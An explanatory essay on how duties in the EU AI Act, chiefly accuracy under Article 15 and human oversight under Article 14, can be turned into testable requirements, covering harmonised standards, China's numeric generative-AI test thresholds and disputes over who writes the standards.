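# Turning legal text into concrete evaluation requirements for AI systems

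## What the law says and what a test needs

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually state the result a company must reach but not how to measure it. They require, for example, that a system be accurate enough, secure enough, or open to effective human oversight. To turn legal text into evaluation requirements, lawyers, engineers, standards committees and auditors derive from each duty statements they can check and tests they can run. The main example of such a law is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028.

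Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which fall under the Act's fullest set of duties, to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists programs that sort job applicants' CVs as high-risk. Before testing such a program against Article 15(1), a tester must decide what it should be accurate at, for whom, how to measure that accuracy, and what level is appropriate.

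The program could predict which applicants a recruiter would shortlist, or which would do the job well a year later. A program that copies recruiters' choices closely may still predict job performance badly. A good average across all applicants can also hide bad results for older applicants or those with foreign diplomas. To measure anything, the tester has to choose a set of applications, people to label the right answers, and a formula that turns errors into a score. Even a very high score is weak evidence by itself that a program works well. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026), a legal and technical study of Article 15(1), discusses a skin cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

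The rest of Article 15 narrows these choices only a little. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy levels and metrics, but it doesn't specify which metrics to use or what levels to reach. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them. The five legal paragraphs in *Article 15*, the European Commission's web copy of the provision, contain the word "appropriate" six times.

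### From duty to evidence

A legal duty is what the law obliges a named party to do or achieve. The company that sells the CV program must ensure that the program has an appropriate level of accuracy. "Appropriate" is an open term, meaning one that the law leaves to judgement. The company turns this duty into a requirement, a statement that an assessor can find met or unmet. The requirement could be "In every age group, the program forwards to the recruiter at least a fixed share of the applicants who have the advertised qualifications."

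To find out whether that is true, the company runs a test, which measures how the system behaves under stated conditions. It could feed the program 2,000 past applications that two experienced recruiters have independently marked as qualified or unqualified. The metric is the quantity the test measures, here the share of qualified applicants that the program forwards. The pass mark is the lowest value of the metric that meets the requirement, say 95% overall and 93% in the age group with the lowest score. These numbers are illustrative, and another company could defend different ones. The evidence is the record that lets someone else follow the judgement, here a dated report with the program's version, the data, the conditions and the score.

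The Act presupposes part of this chain. Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, so a company must choose the pass mark before it sees the score. The company also defines the intended purpose. Article 3(12), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines it as the use the company intends, including the context and conditions given in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that advertises its CV program for every kind of vacancy therefore has more to test than one that restricts it to warehouse jobs.

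Many duties require a control and can be checked without measuring performance. A control is an organisational or design measure, such as a log or a stop function, that an assessor can confirm exists and works. For example, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. To check this, an assessor can rank one applicant with the CV program and see whether an entry appears in the log.

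Checklists easily confuse controls with tests. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance aid from a German research institute, reduces the provision partly to yes-or-no items, including whether accuracy, error rates and limits are documented and whether robustness test reports have been completed. A company whose program misses half of the qualified applicants can truthfully answer yes to both if it recorded its results. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, links Article 15(1) to software containers, which give a program the same isolated environment wherever it runs. Containers are a sensible control for consistency, but they provide no evidence of accuracy. Human oversight needs both controls and tests. A working stop button is a control, but only a test with real recruiters can establish whether they notice bad rankings and overrule them.

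Legislators can also move a duty from one kind of check towards the other, as they did in July 2026. The original Article 4 aimed at a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the staff of companies that make or use AI, which somebody would have had to measure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Companies need not guarantee any specific level in any individual, so they could now plausibly show compliance with a training programme and an attendance list.

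Translation loss is the part of a legal duty that its requirements and tests distort or fail to capture. In the CV example, the recruiters' marks are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the law requires. If the recruiters share a prejudice against older applicants, the program can reach 95% by reproducing it.

### Why legislators use open terms

The vagueness is deliberate. EU product law follows a scheme called the New Legislative Framework. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, a law under this scheme sets only "essential requirements", which state the results to achieve or the risks to address but not the technical means. The detail goes mainly into harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A number fixed in 2024 would have suited that year's systems but not necessarily later ones, and no single number could suit every use, since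 Article 15 covers exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Open terms also let authorities and courts judge a system on facts that legislators did not foresee, and reject a product that scores well but is useless, like the melanoma detector that always gives a negative result.

Legislators used this technique again in 2026. The amending law bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems whose makers did not intend this use, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A tester would still have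 to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

Under the New Legislative Framework, the wording of the law should be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. This approach has worked in many older product sectors, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it much harder to apply to accuracy in AI. At the time of writing, they found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling on what level of accuracy is appropriate. A company that sets its pass mark too low risks a fine of up to €15 million, while one that sets it too high may spend heavily on improvements the law doesn't require or keep a useful product off the market. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also fear that companies will rank models against one another, as machine learning researchers often do, which is little help in judging whether a given model is good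 enough for a given job. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, the other two qualities that Article 15 covers.

In the amending law's second recital, the European Parliament and Council concede part of this: late standards and late national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Open wording is a reasonable way to legislate if somebody specifies the details before the duty applies, but nobody did so in time for the AI Act.

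### Which systems, and which duties

The Act bans some practices, places detailed duties on high-risk systems, adds transparency duties for certain others (such as generators of synthetic images or text) and leaves the rest largely alone. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product safety laws in Annex I, if an outside body must assess that product. Medical devices are an example. Under the 2026 amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the machinery regulation sets the AI requirements instead.

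The other route to the high-risk class is Annex III, a list of uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception never covers a system that profiles people. A CV program that evaluates applicants individually profiles them, so its maker cannot rely on the exception.

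Articles 9 to 15 contain the substantive duties for high-risk systems, each with at least one open term.

| Article | Duty | An open term in it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management system throughout the lifecycle | remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
| 10 | Govern training, validation and test data, and look for bias | "sufficiently representative" |
| 11 | Draw up technical documentation before marketing | "clear and comprehensive" |
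| 12 | Build in automatic logging of events | "appropriate" traceability |
| 13 | Give users the information to interpret and use the output | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | "effectively" overseen |
| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "appropriate level" |

General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and form part of many systems, have a separate chapter. The large language models behind OpenAI's GPT products are examples. Article 53 requires their developers to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in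 more detail, but it doesn't carry the legal benefits of a harmonised standard. If a company builds its CV program on a general-purpose model, the company must meet the high-risk duties for the program, and the model's developer must meet the duties in this chapter.

### Who owes the duties, and who checks

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer that buys the CV program, uses the system under its own authority and must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. An employer that puts its own name on the program, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

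A new provider of this kind may be unable to test the system it is now responsible for. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must therefore supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the requirements in the table above. The provider carries out this assessment itself for nearly all Annex III uses. The European Parliament and Council note that only biometric systems in that annex, such as remote face recognition, currently need outside assessors. For AI in regulated products, the procedure in the relevant product law applies. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its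 own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The seller of the CV program thus writes the requirement, picks the test data, sets the pass mark and declares the result good enough. It is also the first to interpret "appropriate", and it has the most to gain from a lenient interpretation. National market surveillance authorities can examine its work afterwards, and Annex IV requires the seller to document the metrics it used, its reasons for choosing them, and the expected accuracy overall and for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

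### When the duties apply

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates, as amended in 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, definitions and AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement, including against providers of general-purpose models |
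| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had by then published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Many papers and web pages still give the original start date. In recent work, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues date the first fines under the high-risk rules to August 2027, which is four months before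 any of those duties apply.

Some article numbers have changed too. Older texts cite Article 10(5) for the permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Legislators deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and systems outside the high-risk class.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that goes on sale before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to it must follow them only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that first sells its CV program in November 2027 and keeps the design unchanged does not have to show private employers that the program has an appropriate level of accuracy. If the company intends the program for public authorities, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

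## What standards and official guidance already settle

A company that doesn't want to define "appropriate" on its own can look for a harmonised standard. In early December 2026, the AI Act had one such standard with legal effect. It covers how a provider organises its work but doesn't specify how accurate a CV program has to be. China has been more specific about generative AI, with official question counts and pass rates since 2024.

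### From the Commission's request to legal effect

The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The request went to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC. The Commission lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

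CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint technical committee they had set up in June 2021. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Luxembourg's national AI committee, for example, had 28 delegates in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the country's standards authorities. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and advisers but don't write the standards.

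JTC 21 can borrow from international standards, and the Commission prefers this where the content fits, but often it doesn't. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, said in 2024 that the European standards should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Many international AI standards deal instead with risks to the organisation that uses them. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI, has different goals and definitions from the Act, so the Commission requested a new standard on quality management.

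When a working group finishes a draft, it goes to enquiry, where each national standards body circulates it in its own country, collects comments and votes. For example, Slovenia's body issued the draft on quality management as an identical Slovenian draft in January 2026 (SIST, 2026). JTC 21 then works through the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard and change its prefix from "prEN", which marks a draft, to "EN".

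A published standard gains special legal effect under the AI Act only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the law and published its reference (its number and title) in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies, unless they can prove otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which provisions of the Act.

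Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard they consider inadequate, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. Providers don't have to follow the standard. The maker of the CV program can use its own method, but it must then fully justify that method.

### What a provider can do without a cited standard

For most of the Act's technical duties, a provider currently has to make its own case that it complies. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to list the cited standards the provider applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met each requirement and name any other standards or specifications it used. The CV program's maker could use ISO/IEC TS 12791, a published international specification on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression. That would help the maker explain its choices to an authority, but it wouldn't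 give the maker the presumption of conformity.

Article 42 provides two presumptions of conformity that do not depend on a harmonised standard. If a provider has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting in which people will use it, the Act presumes that the system meets Article 10(4), which requires such data. The provider still has to show that the data reflect the setting, which limits the benefit of this presumption. A certificate under an official EU cybersecurity scheme can support a presumption that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers them.

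Providers can also send questions to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes a service desk, opened in October 2025, that takes these questions in any official EU language. An answer can clarify what a provision means but, like the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

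As a fallback, the Commission may adopt common specifications under Article 41. These are technical requirements that it issues itself and that bring the same presumption as a cited standard. It can adopt them only if the standards bodies refused its request, missed the deadline, delivered something that doesn't match the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none likely to appear within a reasonable period.

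The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, which seems to meet the condition about failure. It is harder to argue that no standard is likely within a reasonable period, because drafts are progressing and legislators allowed more time to finish them in 2026 by postponing the duties. Common specifications would also be more binding on companies than standards are, since a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

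The lack of standards affects makers of biometric systems the most. Article 43 lets them assess their own systems only if they have applied cited standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, these makers need an outside assessor.

### Where each standard stands

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first finished standard in the series. Sources called it "harmonised" before it had any legal effect under the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. It became a harmonised standard in the full sense on 14 October 2026, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Before then, a company could buy and follow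 EN 18286 but gained no presumption of conformity from it.

The other standards were still drafts when Portail Qualité listed them in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's October briefing, only one harmonised standard had been published by then.

| Standard | Subject | Main article of the Act | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
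| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, submitted to enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
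| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft |

The part numbers of prEN 18229 have changed, so older references to them can mislead. Older plans put logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, and accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2. In the July 2026 list, logging, transparency and human oversight each have their own part, prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, and there is no general standard on accuracy and robustness. The list includes only the major projects among the 35 that JTC 21 has under development, so work on accuracy may continue under another number. The only European draft it names on measuring accuracy is for computer vision, which doesn't help the maker of a program that reads CVs. An international standard on evaluating systems that process language, ISO/IEC 23282, was also still in development.

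Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that AI is hard to standardise for technical reasons: its behaviour is partly random, it depends heavily on data, and methods for evaluating it are immature. A standard for a steel beam can prescribe a load test because the same beam will bend in much the same way each time, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. Its results on one company's applicants also may not carry over to another's.

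### Documents, controls and methods, but few numbers

Standards differ in how much they leave the provider to decide. A standard can require a document, prescribe a control, specify a measurement method, or set a threshold that the result must meet. EN 18286 mostly requires processes and their documentation. CEN-CENELEC describes it as providing requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector.

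Article 17, the provision behind the standard, requires a provider to have written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen subjects. One of them is the examination, testing and validation of the system before, during and after development, including how often these take place. For the CV program, an auditor can check whether a testing procedure exists, whether it names a responsible person and a schedule, and whether the company ran the tests it had planned. The auditor does not need to judge whether finding 95% of the qualified applicants is good enough.

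The public draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines management-system terms separately from AI Act terms, which reflects the two traditions it joins. Companies have long used management standards to show that they work in an orderly way, and the Act adds duties towards the people an AI system affects. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the favourable view of ANEC, a European consumer organisation that helped to draft the standard. ANEC says the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified, and expects it to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, because orderly testing makes a company more likely to discover a bad result but still lets the company decide what counts as bad.

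Some of the drafts deal more directly with the system itself. The draft on logging, listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, concerns a control, since the system either records the required events or doesn't. The draft on computer vision concerns evaluation methods, so it could settle how to measure accuracy even if it sets no required score. The title of the draft on bias includes the words "concepts, measures and requirements". A common method would help a good deal even without a pass mark, because two providers who measured accuracy the same way would produce comparable figures. There are reasons for standards that apply across sectors to leave the pass mark open, and these relate to how metrics and pass marks are chosen.

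### China's fixed numbers

Chinese law also has open terms. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable. In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. This document became the basis for a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

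TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in uses with special security needs, such as medical information. Providers build their own banks of test questions around these risks and draw samples from those banks. The document sets minimum sizes and pass marks for these tests.

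| What the provider checks | Size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 randomly chosen items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated answers | At least 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
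| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Under another rule, providers shouldn't use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

The two refusal tests work well as a pair because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second, so a provider cannot pass by making its product useless. A single pass mark, like the one in the melanoma example, lacks this protection. Because the requirements are numerical, providers also face much less uncertainty than European companies do. A start-up can work out in advance how many questions it needs and what result it must show, and an official can check the arithmetic in an afternoon.

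The provider writes the questions, so a 90% score depends on how hard they are. Two companies with equally safe models can score differently, and a company can raise its score by writing easier questions. A model can also pass overall while failing badly on one risk. TC260-003 requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the groups on core socialist values and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others, such as infringement of privacy. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that gave unacceptable answers to all 20 would lose only about one percentage point and could still pass. The pass mark also gives every failure the same weight, whether it is a rude answer or instructions for violence.

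Fixed numbers suit the Chinese document partly because its scope is narrower. It covers services that generate text, images or other content for the public, and the authorities mainly want to know whether they find that content acceptable. The EU's high-risk rules cover uses too varied for a single error rate, so each provider chooses a test that suits its own product. As a result, an employer comparing two CV-screening programs may find that their makers declare conformity using different data and metrics.

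The technical texts in both China and the EU contain political judgements. China's list of risks openly includes the state's view of acceptable speech. In the EU, a committee makes value judgements when it decides which harms to count or which groups to compare.

### The decision to speed up the drafts

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organizations' technical boards adopted at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025 because the European drafts were so late. The aim was to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". A draft that passed the enquiry would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry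 would go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start work on right after publication.

The most serious objection to the package is that it postpones comments. A national body might support a draft on bias but point out that its method misses discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. Under the package, the first edition would appear without the correction. If the Commission then cited that edition, providers could use the flawed method and benefit from the presumption of conformity until a new edition replaced it. The Commission could catch the flaw in its review, but it would then have to refuse or restrict a long-awaited standard.

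A second objection is that a small group drafts the text. Standards bodies justify their authority by consensus among everyone who takes part, but people outside the group react to a nearly finished text instead of shaping it, and volunteers from charities or small firms have the least time to react. The boards also bypassed the committee when they made the decision. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) lists JTC 21's next plenary meeting for 18–21 November, a month after the boards had met.

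CEN-CENELEC reply that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that they consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. Delay also harms small companies, which need a standard because they are less able than large ones to pay lawyers to work out what Article 15 means. An imperfect standard in 2026 may be worth more to them than a good one in 2028. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how companies were dealing with the coming standards, with particular attention to start-ups and smaller firms.

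The package has drawbacks and has so far produced few results. JTC 21 has finished only one standard for the Act, on quality management, and that standard was already about to enter its enquiry when the boards announced their decision. The logging draft entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the planned date of 12 February 2025.

### Who should write the rules

The argument over speed is part of an older dispute about whether private committees should do this work. Harmonised standards developed around products such as lifts and toys, where engineers could settle most questions with measurements. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. A committee that writes a standard on bias has to decide which groups a provider must compare and which differences between them it must explain. Engineers can judge what a method measures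 and how reliable it is, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much unequal treatment a society should accept.

Industry's large presence on the committees makes this more contentious. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than a tenth for civil society. This doesn't show that companies got the text they wanted. Companies also have much of the practical knowledge needed to write a standard that can be implemented, and without that it wouldn't protect anyone. But drafting takes years of largely unpaid meetings, and a firm that will have to follow the standard has much more reason than a charity to pay for someone's time.

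CEN-CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. They cite a task group on inclusiveness that has run workshops and surveys and published newsletters. The publicly funded StandICT.eu programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts for standards work across information technology, according to the European Commission. Since a 2022 reform of the EU's standardisation law, only national standards bodies may take the key decisions on standards that the Commission has requested, so companies cannot vote on them directly. Companies can still influence the text as experts and within their national delegations.

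Corporate Europe Observatory also put its concerns to the Commission. The European Commission (2025) replied that it works closely with CEN and CENELEC but does not interfere in how they work, and that it "is not responsible for the content they produce". It said its power is to review a finished standard and decide whether to endorse it.

That answer fits badly with the reasons the EU's Court of Justice gave for treating harmonised standards as law. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after stone laid under the floors of a Dublin youth centre swelled and damaged the building. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission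 had initiated, managed and monitored the process. If the Commission now plays down its responsibility for the content, it weakens one of the grounds for giving legal effect to a privately written standard.

The same reasoning also affects who may read the standards. National standards bodies sell the texts and fund part of their work from the sales, so a job applicant may have to pay to learn what the maker of a CV program had to do. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect copyright. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards are part of EU law and people must be able to know the law. The judges didn't decide whether standards can have copyright at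 all, and they didn't order the standards bodies to put every text online for free. But the ruling gives people strong grounds to request a cited standard, such as EN 18286, from the Commission.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asking how the Commission makes sure that CEN and CENELEC work transparently, inclusively and accountably. The Commission replied in February 2026 and described how it reviews each standard before citing it. In a follow-up letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the process and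 what its officials do in JTC 21.

When the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken "concrete steps" on the concerns in the complaint. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards.

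The Ombudsman's independent inquiry found no fault in the Commission's conduct, but she still considers the process too closed, so both the Commission and its critics can cite the outcome. The finding covers only the Commission, since the Ombudsman has no power over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, and her requests to the Commission aren't binding. Her request came six weeks after the citation of EN 18286, but it can still influence the drafts on risk management, bias and human oversight, where the committees have to make harder value judgements than they did on quality management.

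## Breaking a legal duty into requirements that can be checked

Until CEN and CENELEC finish their standard on human oversight, the maker of the CV program has to work out for itself what Article 14 requires it to build and test. The method is older than the AI Act. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote much of a British statute as if-then rules for a computer. The program could work out whether someone was a British citizen from facts about their birth and parents. It had no rule for deciding whether someone was "of good character", so its user had to answer that question.

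Travis Breaux and Annie Antón did similar work for software developers in *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (2008). They extracted each party's rights and obligations from the US privacy rule for health records, along with the conditions and exceptions. A developer could then trace a software requirement back to the passage it came from.

### From Article 14 to six requirements

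For the AI Act, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the system's role and intended use.
2. Mark who owes what to whom.
3. Split compound duties.
4. List conditions and exceptions.
5. Flag the open terms.
6. Attach an authority to each reading.
7. Decide whether a control, a test or both can show compliance.

Suppose the CV program ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and a recruiter then decides whom to invite. This use matters under Article 14, which emphasizes the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in systems that give people recommendations for their decisions. If the program instead rejected applicants by itself, the recruiter would need a chance to step in before the rejection letters went out.

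The provision, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* as of July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the employer to carry out. Under Article 26(2), the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both duties protect the applicants, who have no part in the oversight.

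Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Understanding and monitoring need separate requirements because a recruiter may know the program's limits from the manual and still not notice when it starts to malfunction.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has to explain any measure it leaves out. Article 14(5) adds that two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses. The CV program doesn't use remote biometric identification, but the provider should still record why the rule doesn't apply, in case a later version does.

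The terms open to interpretation include "effectively", "properly understand" and "correctly interpret". For each one, the provider writes down its reading and cites a source that supports it. Article 14 has no cited standard or court ruling yet, so the best available source is guidance from a supervisory authority. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, has a guideline on Article 14, but it refers to the June 2024 text, so a provider must check it against the 2026 amendments.

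If no authority exists for a reading, the provider should label the reading as its own and give reasons. People who turn law into code once treated the job as literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* how researchers now question that approach and try different strategies of interpretation.

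For the CV program, the result could look like this:

| Requirement | Provision | Ways to show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters can name the kinds of application that the program ranks unreliably | 14(4)(a) | Control: the instructions list them. Test: question recruiters after training |
| Recruiters notice when the program starts to malfunction | 14(4)(a) | Control: a monitoring screen exists. Test: simulate a fault |
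| Recruiters catch wrong rankings instead of accepting them | 14(1), 14(4)(b) | Control: training covers over-reliance. Test: plant errors |
| Recruiters correctly interpret the scores and the reasons shown with them | 14(4)(c) | Test: ask recruiters to explain sample results |
| A recruiter can reverse any ranking before it affects the applicant | 14(4)(d) | Control: try the function |
| A recruiter can stop the program safely, and waiting applications go to a person | 14(4)(e) | Control: stop the program and follow the applications |

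For some related duties, the only evidence is a document. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider can explain why it thinks its measures meet that standard, and an authority can disagree, but no experiment can settle whether they do. An appointment letter can show that a recruiter has formal authority to overrule the program, but not whether her manager will hold it against her when she does.

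### Do overseers catch planted errors?

To test the third requirement in the table, the provider could let the program rank 200 past applications and then move 20 well-qualified applicants to the bottom. Recruiters with the usual training would review the list at their usual pace, without knowing where the errors are. The provider would measure the share of planted errors that they reverse. It also needs to measure the share of correct rankings that they wrongly overturn, since a recruiter who distrusted every ranking would catch every error. A comparison group that never sees the rankings would show whether the program makes recruiters worse at spotting good applicants.

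Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, and Article 14(2) gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks. An on-screen warning about automation bias achieves neither if recruiters click past it and accept bad rankings. A provider could read Article 14(4)(b) on its own to mean that the warning is enough, because it refers to overseers being able to "remain aware" of automation bias. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that compliance tests will be complex.

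The planted-error test has weaknesses. Recruiters who know about the test may pay more attention than usual, and one error in ten may be far more than they would see at work, which also keeps them alert. A poor result may be due to a confusing screen designed by the provider or to an employer that allows only 20 seconds per application. The provider should therefore state a reasonable workload in its instructions and test the program under that workload.

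### A mapping of the high-risk duties

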